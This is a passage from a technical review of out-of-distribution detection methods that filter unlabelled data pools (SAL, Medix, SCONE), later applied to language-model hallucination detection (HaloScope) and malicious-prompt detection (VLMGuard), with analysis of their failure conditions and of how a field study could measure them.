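The two tables do not show that SAL handles unseen OOD inputs much better than Medix. Both experiments include WOODS and use the same web images and house numbers, yet the FPR95 of WOODS is 5.70% with CIFAR-10 and 69.41% with CIFAR-100. The choice of ID dataset, or the way each group ran WOODS, can produce a gap this large even if the filters perform equally well.

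A smaller change can also cause detection errors. Tiny ImageNet has a cropped version, made of small patches of photographs, and a resized version, made of whole photographs shrunk down. Du and colleagues put one version in the pool and tested on the other, with CIFAR-100 as ID data. SAL accepted 19.30% of the cropped images and 43.11% of the resized ones. TSL, one of the methods for small labelled sets, accepted 29.48% and 57.52%.

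The photographs come from the same classes in both versions, so the detector's training data included the same kinds of object, framed differently. The resized images may be harder because they usually show a whole object, as CIFAR images do. Training on patches teaches the detector to reject fragments and close-ups, which helps little with a complete, shrunken animal.

### Near OOD

Near-OOD inputs closely resemble the ID data, so they can be hard to detect even when the pool contains them. Du and colleagues used CIFAR-10 as ID data and put CIFAR-100 images in the pool at π = 0.1. SAL accepted 24.51% of new CIFAR-100 images, and WOODS accepted 38.92%. When they used 50 of CIFAR-100's classes as ID and the other 50 as OOD, SAL accepted 29.71% and WOODS 41.28%.

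These pools match the test images as closely as the pools that gave SAL its 0.71% average on CIFAR-10. But the ID and OOD images now have the same size, style and origin, so the detector has to rely on what the images show. The drop in performance supports the suspicion that the very low scores on house numbers and scenes come partly from telling datasets apart.

SAL is still useful here. If 100 of every 1,000 inputs are near-OOD and the threshold accepts 95% of the ID inputs, the classifier receives 855 ID inputs and about 25 OOD ones. The OOD share of its inputs falls from 10% to 2.8%. At the 0.71% false-positive rate, it would fall below 0.1%.

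The resized Tiny ImageNet test comes closest to combining the two difficulties, because its images resemble CIFAR's and the pool lacks their exact type. Its 43% is probably a better estimate of performance on a new, similar-looking class than any of the matched-pool averages.

### Known classes that look different

The usual mixture formula can only count a snow-covered car as OOD, even though cars are a known class. Bai, Canal and colleagues proposed SCONE in 2023 to give such inputs a place of their own:

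P_wild = (1 − π_c − π_s) P_in + π_c P_shifted + π_s P_out.

P_shifted covers inputs from known classes whose appearance has changed, and P_out covers inputs from unknown classes. A system should classify the first kind and reject the second.

SCONE keeps the objective of WOODS but requires most labelled inputs to have energy below a negative margin η, rather than below zero.

Suppose snow raises a car's energy by 4. WOODS can satisfy its constraint with ordinary cars at −1, but snow-covered cars are then at +3 and the detector rejects them. With η = −5, ordinary cars must have energies below −5, so snow-covered cars have energies below −1. The detector accepts them even though no labelled example shows snow.

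This works only if training preserves the similarity between the two kinds of car. The objective still rewards the network for giving snow-covered cars energy above zero, because they are in the pool. With π_c = 0.5 and π_s = 0.1, rejecting every shifted input would lower the accepted share of the pool by 50 percentage points, while rejecting every OOD input would lower it by only 10. The margin helps because a network that assigns very low energy to ordinary cars can't easily assign high energy to cars that look similar. It should help less as the shift grows, and it can also keep the network from rejecting a helicopter that resembles a known vehicle.

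In their CIFAR-10 experiments, Bai and colleagues used corrupted CIFAR-10 images as the shifted part of the pool. SCONE classified these images much more accurately than WOODS did, but it was less reliable at detecting images of house numbers as OOD. Choosing η therefore involves a trade-off between misclassifying shifted inputs and failing to detect OOD ones, and the pool has no labels to distinguish the two kinds of input.

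SAL and Medix have no such margin. Neither paper reports a test in which the ID part is shifted, although Abbas and colleagues acknowledge that real pools may be noisy, corrupted or inconsistently sampled. If the filter flags snow-covered cars, the second stage trains on them as outliers, and there are no labelled snow-covered cars to offset the error.

### Blurred and rare inputs

Whether the filter flags such an input depends mostly on how confident the classifier is. Suppose blur changes a car's softmax output from (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) to (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) without changing its features. The last-layer gradient keeps its direction but becomes six times as long. SAL squares the projection, so the car's filtering score rises by a factor of 36, ignoring the small reference gradient. A threshold set on sharp images could easily be low enough to flag the blurred car.

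To see what this does to the candidates, take a pool of 10,000 images with π = 0.1, in which a tenth of the ID images are blurred. Let the filter catch 70% of the OOD images and flag 60% of the blurred ID images and 3% of the sharp ones:

| Pool images | Number in pool | Number flagged |
|---|---|---|
| OOD | 1,000 | 700 |
| ID, blurred | 900 | 540 |
| ID, sharp | 8,100 | 243 |

In this example, which uses invented flagging rates, blurred ID images make up 36% of the candidates. If they make up only 1% of the labelled data, the detector will learn to reject blurred images, and a test on sharp images won't reveal this. Blur can also leave the classifier confident or shorten the feature vector, and then the filter may not react to it.

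The filter can wrongly flag every image from a rare group of inliers while barely changing the average inlier error. Suppose that 0.5% of the ID images in both the pool and the labelled data show pedestrians in wheelchairs, and that the filter flags all 45 in the pool. With SAL's measured errors at π = 0.1, the candidate set holds 700 OOD and 333 ID images, so these 45 make up 4.4% of it. That is almost nine times their share of the labelled data, and an ideal second-stage detector would give such images a probability of about 0.9 of being OOD.

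Rejecting the whole group lowers ID acceptance by half a percentage point, well within the 5% rejection rate that FPR95 allows. Reporting inlier error by class or subgroup would reveal the problem, but neither Du and colleagues nor Abbas and colleagues do so.

Medix treats these inputs somewhat differently because it scores an input by how far the pool's median moves towards the reference gradient when that input is left out. In each coordinate, removing a value slightly above the median has the same effect as removing one far above it. An input's score therefore depends on which side of the median its coordinates are on, and hardly at all on how far away they are.

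A mildly blurred car can thus score as high as a badly blurred one. The same property could help detect the helicopter that the classifier confidently calls a car, because its gradient, though short, may still lie on the opposite side of the median from the reference gradient in many coordinates. No published experiment tests either effect.

### OOD inputs in the labelled data

Filters also assume that the labelled training set contains only ID inputs. In *Beyond Clean Training Data*, Li, Kang and Kim (2025) broke this assumption by mixing OOD images into the training data and giving them random labels from the known classes. The table shows the range of AUROC across eight existing detectors, none of which uses an unlabelled pool.

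| Training data | 1% OOD | 2% OOD |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits, with EMNIST letters as OOD | 74.7–84.8 | 73.2–82.3 |
| CIFAR-10, with CelebA faces as OOD | 56.9–63.4 | 55.2–62.2 |

Going from 1% to 2% lowered every detector's scores by one to slightly over three points, except for G-ODIN on MNIST. Its scores are identical in both rows of the published results, probably because of a copying error.

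Li and colleagues reduce the damage by reweighting the training images. All weights start at 1. During training, the weights of images that appear OOD under the current model move towards 0, or towards −1 for detectors that can learn from negative examples. At 1% contamination, this raised AUROC by 11 to 14 points on MNIST and by 2 to 7 on CIFAR-10. On clean training sets from other datasets, it changed AUROC by at most 0.1 points, which suggests that the gains on contaminated data come from reducing the effect of the contamination.

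These detectors are weak on CIFAR-10, and several of them model images without classifying them, so the size of the effect may not carry over to SAL or Medix. The direction of the effect on pool-based methods is easier to work out. Let κ be the OOD share of the labelled data and r(x) = p_out(x)/p_in(x). The density of the pool divided by the density of the labelled data is

[(1 − π) + π r(x)] / [(1 − κ) + κ r(x)].

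This rises with r only if π is greater than κ, and then it cannot exceed π/κ. With 10% OOD in the pool and 1% in the labelled data, even the most obvious helicopter is at most ten times as common in the pool as in the labelled data. With 1% in each, the two datasets have the same distribution, so a classifier cannot learn to separate them.

A filter can restore some of the contrast. If 68% of the candidates and 1% of the labelled data are OOD, the limit rises from 10 to 68. But the filter also depends on the labelled data, because SAL sets its threshold so that 5% of labelled inputs score above it. If 1% of the labelled inputs are OOD and all of them score very high, the threshold rises until only about 4% of the ID inputs exceed it. The filter then flags fewer ID inputs but also misses more OOD ones.

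*Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* shows a similar result for conformal methods, which judge an input by ranking its score among those of a reference set. When outliers contaminate the reference set in non-adversarial settings, the false-alarm rate stays at or below its target, but the methods usually detect fewer outliers. The proposed remedy is to have people label a limited number of suspicious reference inputs and remove the outliers among them. A developer using SAL could do the same with the highest-scoring labelled images.

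This assumes that labelled OOD images have high scores. A network that has memorised a helicopter under the label "car" gives that image a short gradient, and it may also give short gradients to similar helicopters in the pool. The filter would then miss those helicopters even though the threshold hardly moves.

Test sets can be contaminated as well. *Beyond Clean Training Data* cites an audit of ImageNet benchmarks in which up to 59.5% of the supposedly OOD images from Places belonged to ImageNet classes. Correctly accepting such an image lowers a detector's score.

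### Filter settings and pseudo-labels

Abbas and colleagues searched for Medix's stopping value ε between 0.00005 and 0.05, a thousandfold range, and for k between 4,000 and 20,000. A value of ε that suits one pool is unlikely to suit a pool of a different size.

Medix stops when removing any single remaining input would bring the median closer to the reference gradient by less than ε. Removing one input moves the median in each coordinate by no more than the gap between neighbouring values, and that gap shrinks in proportion as the pool grows. With 2,048 independent coordinates and a standard deviation of 1, one removal can change the distance by on the order of 0.01 in a pool of 15,000 and 0.0001 in a pool of a million. With ε fixed at 0.005, the filter could run for several rounds on the small pool but stop almost immediately on the large one, however many OOD inputs remained.

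SAL's threshold doesn't have this problem, since it comes from the scores of ID data. Its weak point is the pseudo-labels. At π = 0.1 with Textures, the filter's errors were smaller on CIFAR-10, where the classifier is more accurate:

| ID data | Outlier error | Inlier error | OOD share of candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.17 | 0.018 | 84% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.30 | 0.037 | 68% |

Du and colleagues attribute the difference to pseudo-labels, which are more often wrong on CIFAR-100. Low confidence, which is also more common on CIFAR-100, is the likelier reason that the filter wrongly flags ID images. The predicted label gives the shortest last-layer gradient of any label, so an ID image that the classifier confidently misclassifies will usually still pass as ID.

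SAL's test with random labels doesn't settle this, because such labels are much worse than a trained classifier's predictions. An experiment with classifiers of varying accuracy on the same ID dataset would separate the effect of pseudo-label errors from that of having more classes.

### Failure conditions

In the last column, "derived" means the failure follows from a calculation under simplified assumptions, and "conjectured" means it is plausible but untested.

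| Condition | How detection fails | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| OOD inputs are rare in the pool | Flagged ID inputs outnumber flagged OOD inputs | Measured for SAL down to π = 0.05; extrapolated to 0.01 |
| The OOD type at test time is missing from the pool | The detector has no examples of what it should reject | Measured for SAL, Medix and WOODS |
| OOD inputs closely resemble ID inputs | Few features separate the two groups | Measured for SAL and WOODS |
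| The classifier is confident on OOD inputs | Short gradients keep them below SAL's threshold | Derived |
| Known classes look different in the pool | The detector learns to reject the new appearance | Measured for WOODS; derived for SAL and Medix |
| ID inputs are blurred | Lower confidence lengthens their gradients, so the filter flags them | Conjectured |
| A valid group of ID inputs is rare | The filter can flag the whole group without much effect on average errors | Derived; nobody has measured how often it happens |
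| The labelled data contain OOD inputs | The contrast with the pool shrinks and SAL's threshold rises | Measured for detectors without a pool; derived for SAL |
| k exceeds the number of OOD inputs | Medix has to flag ID inputs to fill the batch | Derived |
| The pool grows but ε stays the same | Medix stops before it has removed the OOD inputs | Derived |
| Pseudo-labels are unreliable | Gradients no longer separate ID from OOD inputs | Measured for SAL with random labels; conjectured for ordinary classifier errors |

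## Data gathered from systems in use

The SAL and Medix experiments use simulated pools, whereas the contents of a deployed system's pool depend on its users and surroundings. Researchers have since applied the filtering of unlabelled pools to language models, whose everyday use produces many unlabelled prompts and answers.

### HaloScope: false answers

Du, Xiao and Li (2024), in *HaloScope*, apply the mixture formula to a language model's answers. Truthful answers replace the ID inputs, and hallucinations, which are fluent but false answers, replace the OOD ones. The contamination share π is then the model's error rate, so the experimenters do not set it directly. The method has four steps:

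1. Run the model on each question together with its answer, and take the embedding f (the activations at a chosen layer) of the last token.
2. Subtract the pool's average embedding, and find the top k singular vectors v_j with their singular values σ_j.
3. Give each answer the score (1/k) Σ_j σ_j ⟨f, v_j⟩².
4. Treat answers that score above a threshold as hallucinations and the rest as truthful, and train a small classifier to separate them.

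This is close to SAL's score but uses embeddings instead of gradients. Unlike a gradient, an embedding can have a large norm even when the model is confident, so a false answer can still stand out.

HaloScope has no labelled ID data to use as a reference point, so it measures each embedding relative to the average of the pool, which includes hallucinations. Suppose true and false answers form two equally tight clusters and 70% of the answers are false. The average then lies closer to the false cluster, so the truthful answers get higher scores. This could happen on TruthfulQA, one of the test sets, because its questions invite common misconceptions.

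Du, Xiao and Li simulated their pools with public question-answering datasets. Of TruthfulQA's 817 questions, they kept a quarter for testing and 100 for choosing settings, and the model's answers to the other 512 formed the pool. These are the AUROC figures for LLaMA-2-7b-chat, in percent:

| Dataset | HaloScope | Best competing method |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 78.64 | 67.95 |
| TriviaQA | 77.40 | 75.96 |
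| CoQA | 76.42 | 74.70 |
| TydiQA-GP | 94.04 | 80.38 |

On TruthfulQA, a classifier trained on the same answers with their true labels reached 81.04%, only 2.4 points more than HaloScope. But HaloScope's result varies by about that much. It fell to 75.50% with 500 pool answers instead of 512, and to 76.39% with a different random split. Removing twelve answers is unlikely to lower the result by three points, so chance probably accounts for much of that drop.

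HaloScope also needs some labels. Du, Xiao and Li use the 100 held-out questions, with known answers, to choose the layer, k and the threshold. The labels let them pick settings that give false answers high scores, which they couldn't do from the unlabelled pool alone.

### VLMGuard: malicious prompts

Fang, Chen and colleagues (2024) use nearly the same procedure in *VLMGuard* to find malicious prompts sent to vision-language models, which take an image and text together. To imitate rare attacks, they kept all the benign prompts from public datasets and added only enough malicious ones to make π = 0.005. Average AUROC over three combinations of datasets was 93.00% with LLaVA-1.6-7B and 94.79% with Qwen2.5-VL-7B. GPT-5.4 reached 89.40% when asked for the probability that each prompt would cause a harmful answer.

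They also report how well the filter works on one of these combinations, which has 1,275 benign prompts. The counts below follow from their percentages:

| π | Malicious prompts in pool | Prompts flagged | Malicious among flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 6 | 20 | 5 |
| 0.01 | 13 | 31 | 11 |
| 0.05 | 67 | 113 | 62 |
| 0.1 | 142 | 213 | 135 |

SAL's experiments go no lower than π = 0.05. The top two rows give some evidence about rarer contamination, although they use embeddings rather than gradients. At π = 0.005, three quarters of the candidates were benign, yet the trained classifier had an AUROC of 91.95%. With a single malicious prompt in the pool, its AUROC was still 88.16%.

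It is hard to see how one example could teach a classifier that much. The 100 labelled prompts that Fang, Chen and colleagues used to choose the layer, k and the threshold may be part of the explanation. They computed AUROC on this set, which requires both malicious and benign prompts, but a random hundred at π = 0.005 would usually contain no malicious ones. The set was therefore probably much richer in attacks than the pool. If even a tenth of it was malicious, it held ten attacks, compared with six in the pool. Training a classifier on those 100 labels alone would show how much the pool adds, but their supervised comparison uses fully labelled training sets.

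Fang, Chen and colleagues ran another test relevant to the problem of familiar inputs that look unusual. They added 200 benign questions from MMMU, a benchmark of academic problems with images, to the pool. By their measure, these questions differ more from the ordinary benign prompts than the malicious prompts do, yet the classifier gave new MMMU questions low scores. This is encouraging but puzzling, because 200 unusual prompts should affect the top singular vectors far more than six malicious ones, so the filter should have flagged the MMMU questions. The labelled prompts may have led to a choice of layer or directions that avoided this.

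False alarms are also a problem when attacks are rare. On another combination of datasets, a threshold that flagged 1% of benign prompts caught 74.5% of malicious ones. If a service received a million prompts with π = 0.005, it would flag 3,725 malicious prompts and 9,950 benign ones. Tightening the threshold to flag 0.1% of benign prompts would cut the false alarms to 995 but catch only about 1,660 of the 5,000 attacks.

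Fang, Chen and colleagues state that they took all their data from public safety benchmarks and collected no private user prompts. Their π of 0.005 is therefore an assumption about deployment rather than a measurement.

### Later tests of the embedding filter

*PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) compared 22 hallucination detectors on six datasets. On HaluBench, where models answer freely and an automatic judge labels the answers, two detectors trained with labels reached an AUROC of about 0.91, while every label-free detector, including HaloScope, was near chance. On RAGTruth, no detector of either kind scored above 0.57.

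RAGTruth is the closest of the six to data from a system in use, because its answers come from a retrieval system running normally and human experts labelled them afterwards. Hallucinations make up at least 31% of the 500 answers in the study, far more than the 0.5% that VLMGuard assumes for attacks. However, RAGTruth is a benchmark rather than a service log, so this figure may not match the rate that users see.

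The comparison may be unfair to HaloScope. Hussain and Kantarcioglu describe its score as the reconstruction error, the part of an embedding that the top singular vectors leave out. The original method scores the part they capture, then trains a classifier, a step their description omits. *HalluSAE* (2026) reports a better result for HaloScope, 84.37% on HaluEval. However, Hussain and Kantarcioglu's version of HaluEval was so easy that comparing the answers' wording alone reached 0.98, so phrasing may also explain part of the 84.37%. In *OpenHalDet*, a benchmark that two of HaloScope's three authors helped to write, Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) compared 16 detectors on 17 datasets and concluded that access to a model's internals raises the best achievable performance but does not guarantee robust gains.

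A label-free filter can fail even when the embeddings contain the needed information. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) uses labels to find the direction from the average truthful embedding to the average hallucinated one. Projecting onto this direction alone gives an AUROC of 0.834, and removing it reduces detection to chance. If the projections are normally distributed with equal spread, an AUROC of 0.834 means the two averages are 1.37 standard deviations apart.

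The gap between the groups adds π(1 − π)d² to the variance along this direction, in units of the variance within each group. This increases the variance by 47% at π = 0.5 and by 17% at π = 0.1. If the variance due to topic or answer length is 50% greater than the variance within each group, the top singular vector will follow topic or length instead. Using more singular vectors helps only if they also capture the truthfulness direction.

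VLMGuard's proof has the same limitation. It guarantees that the top singular vector points roughly towards the malicious prompts only if π(1 − π)Δ², where Δ is the distance between the group averages, is at least twice the largest variance within the groups. At π = 0.005, the averages must be 20 standard deviations apart. Fang, Chen and colleagues therefore measure directly how much of the difference the top k vectors capture.

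Some later methods use labels from the start. *Steer LLM Latents for Hallucination Detection* (2025) combines a small labelled set with unlabelled answers. It assigns each unlabelled answer to a class by comparing the answer's embedding with a typical embedding for each class. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025) treats detecting malicious prompts as an OOD problem but trains on labelled examples of both malicious and benign prompts.

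### Asking people to label part of the pool

*Out-of-Distribution Learning with Human Feedback* (Bai, Du and colleagues, 2025) uses SAL's gradient score to choose which images from the unlabelled pool people should label. An annotator assigns each selected image to one of the known classes or marks it as belonging to none of them. Images from known classes then help train the classifier, and the others help train the detector.

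The pool is again simulated, using SCONE's three-part mixture. Half of it consists of CIFAR-10 images with added noise, a tenth consists of textures, and the rest are ordinary CIFAR-10 images. Detection of textures improved with the number of labels:

| Labels | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 22.16 | 91.34 |
| 500 | 7.50 | 97.45 |
| 1,000 | 4.91 | 98.28 |
| 2,000 | 3.60 | 98.90 |

Without human labels, SCONE had an FPR95 of 37.15% on the same mixture, and WOODS had 39.10%. A hundred labels are enough to get a lower FPR95 than either, but not lower than the Mahalanobis detector's 15.00%. That detector measures distance from the training data and uses no pool. With 1,000 labels, the classifier correctly recognised 90.31% of the noisy images, compared with 85.56% for SCONE.

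Most of this gain comes from having labels at all. Labelling 1,000 randomly chosen images gave an FPR95 of 9.45%, and choosing the images by gradient score lowered it by another 4.5 points. Choosing images whose two most likely classes had similar probabilities, a standard active-learning technique, gave 6.37%.

SAL is missing from the main comparison, so the gain over fully unlabelled gradient filtering is unknown. SAL's experiments used pools without noisy images, and the images selected here suggest that it would have trouble with this pool. Of the 100 images with the highest gradient scores, 43 were textures, 57 were noisy images of known classes and none were ordinary images. SAL would train its detector to reject all 100. An annotator can prevent this mistake by labelling a noisy car as a car. The selection is direct evidence that the gradient score can flag known classes whose appearance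 has changed, at least when the change is added noise.

Labels for only the most unusual images are of little use for estimating π. The 100 most unusual images included no ordinary ones, although ordinary images made up 40% of the pool. A developer with a fixed labelling budget could therefore reserve part of it for a random sample.

### What a field study would have to record

The papers on SAL, Medix and the human-feedback method test their gradient filters on simulated pools of unlabelled data. None reports the share of out-of-distribution inputs in data from a deployed system, such as a hospital scanner, a camera trap or a car.

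A field study would need to collect inputs in the order they arrive and record the time and device for each, so that researchers can group consecutive video frames. Experts would then label a random sample before any filter is applied. They would need separate labels for unknown classes, known classes that look different, and images they can't agree on, because a single OOD label would not distinguish snow-covered cars from unknown classes.

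The filter's outlier error is the hardest quantity to measure, and it can't be estimated from the flagged inputs alone. Suppose a filter flags 2,000 of 100,000 inputs, and experts check all 2,000 and find 700 OOD inputs. They also check 1,000 of the 98,000 unflagged inputs and find three OOD inputs. The best estimate is that the filter missed 294 OOD inputs, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 60 to 860, so the outlier error could be anywhere from 8% to 55%.

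The test inputs should come from a later period than the pool, and π should be measured again. In *SHAM-Bench* (2026), hallucination detectors tended to reproduce the hallucination rates of their training data. One detector, trained on a dataset in which 96% of examples contained hallucinations, predicted too many hallucinations on data where they were less common. A detector trained on data from an unusual month could make the same kind of error when conditions return to normal.

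The study would also have to count the labels used to choose settings and compare the filter with a classifier trained on those labels alone. It would need to include the same second-stage detector trained on the whole pool, a baseline missing from the simulated experiments.
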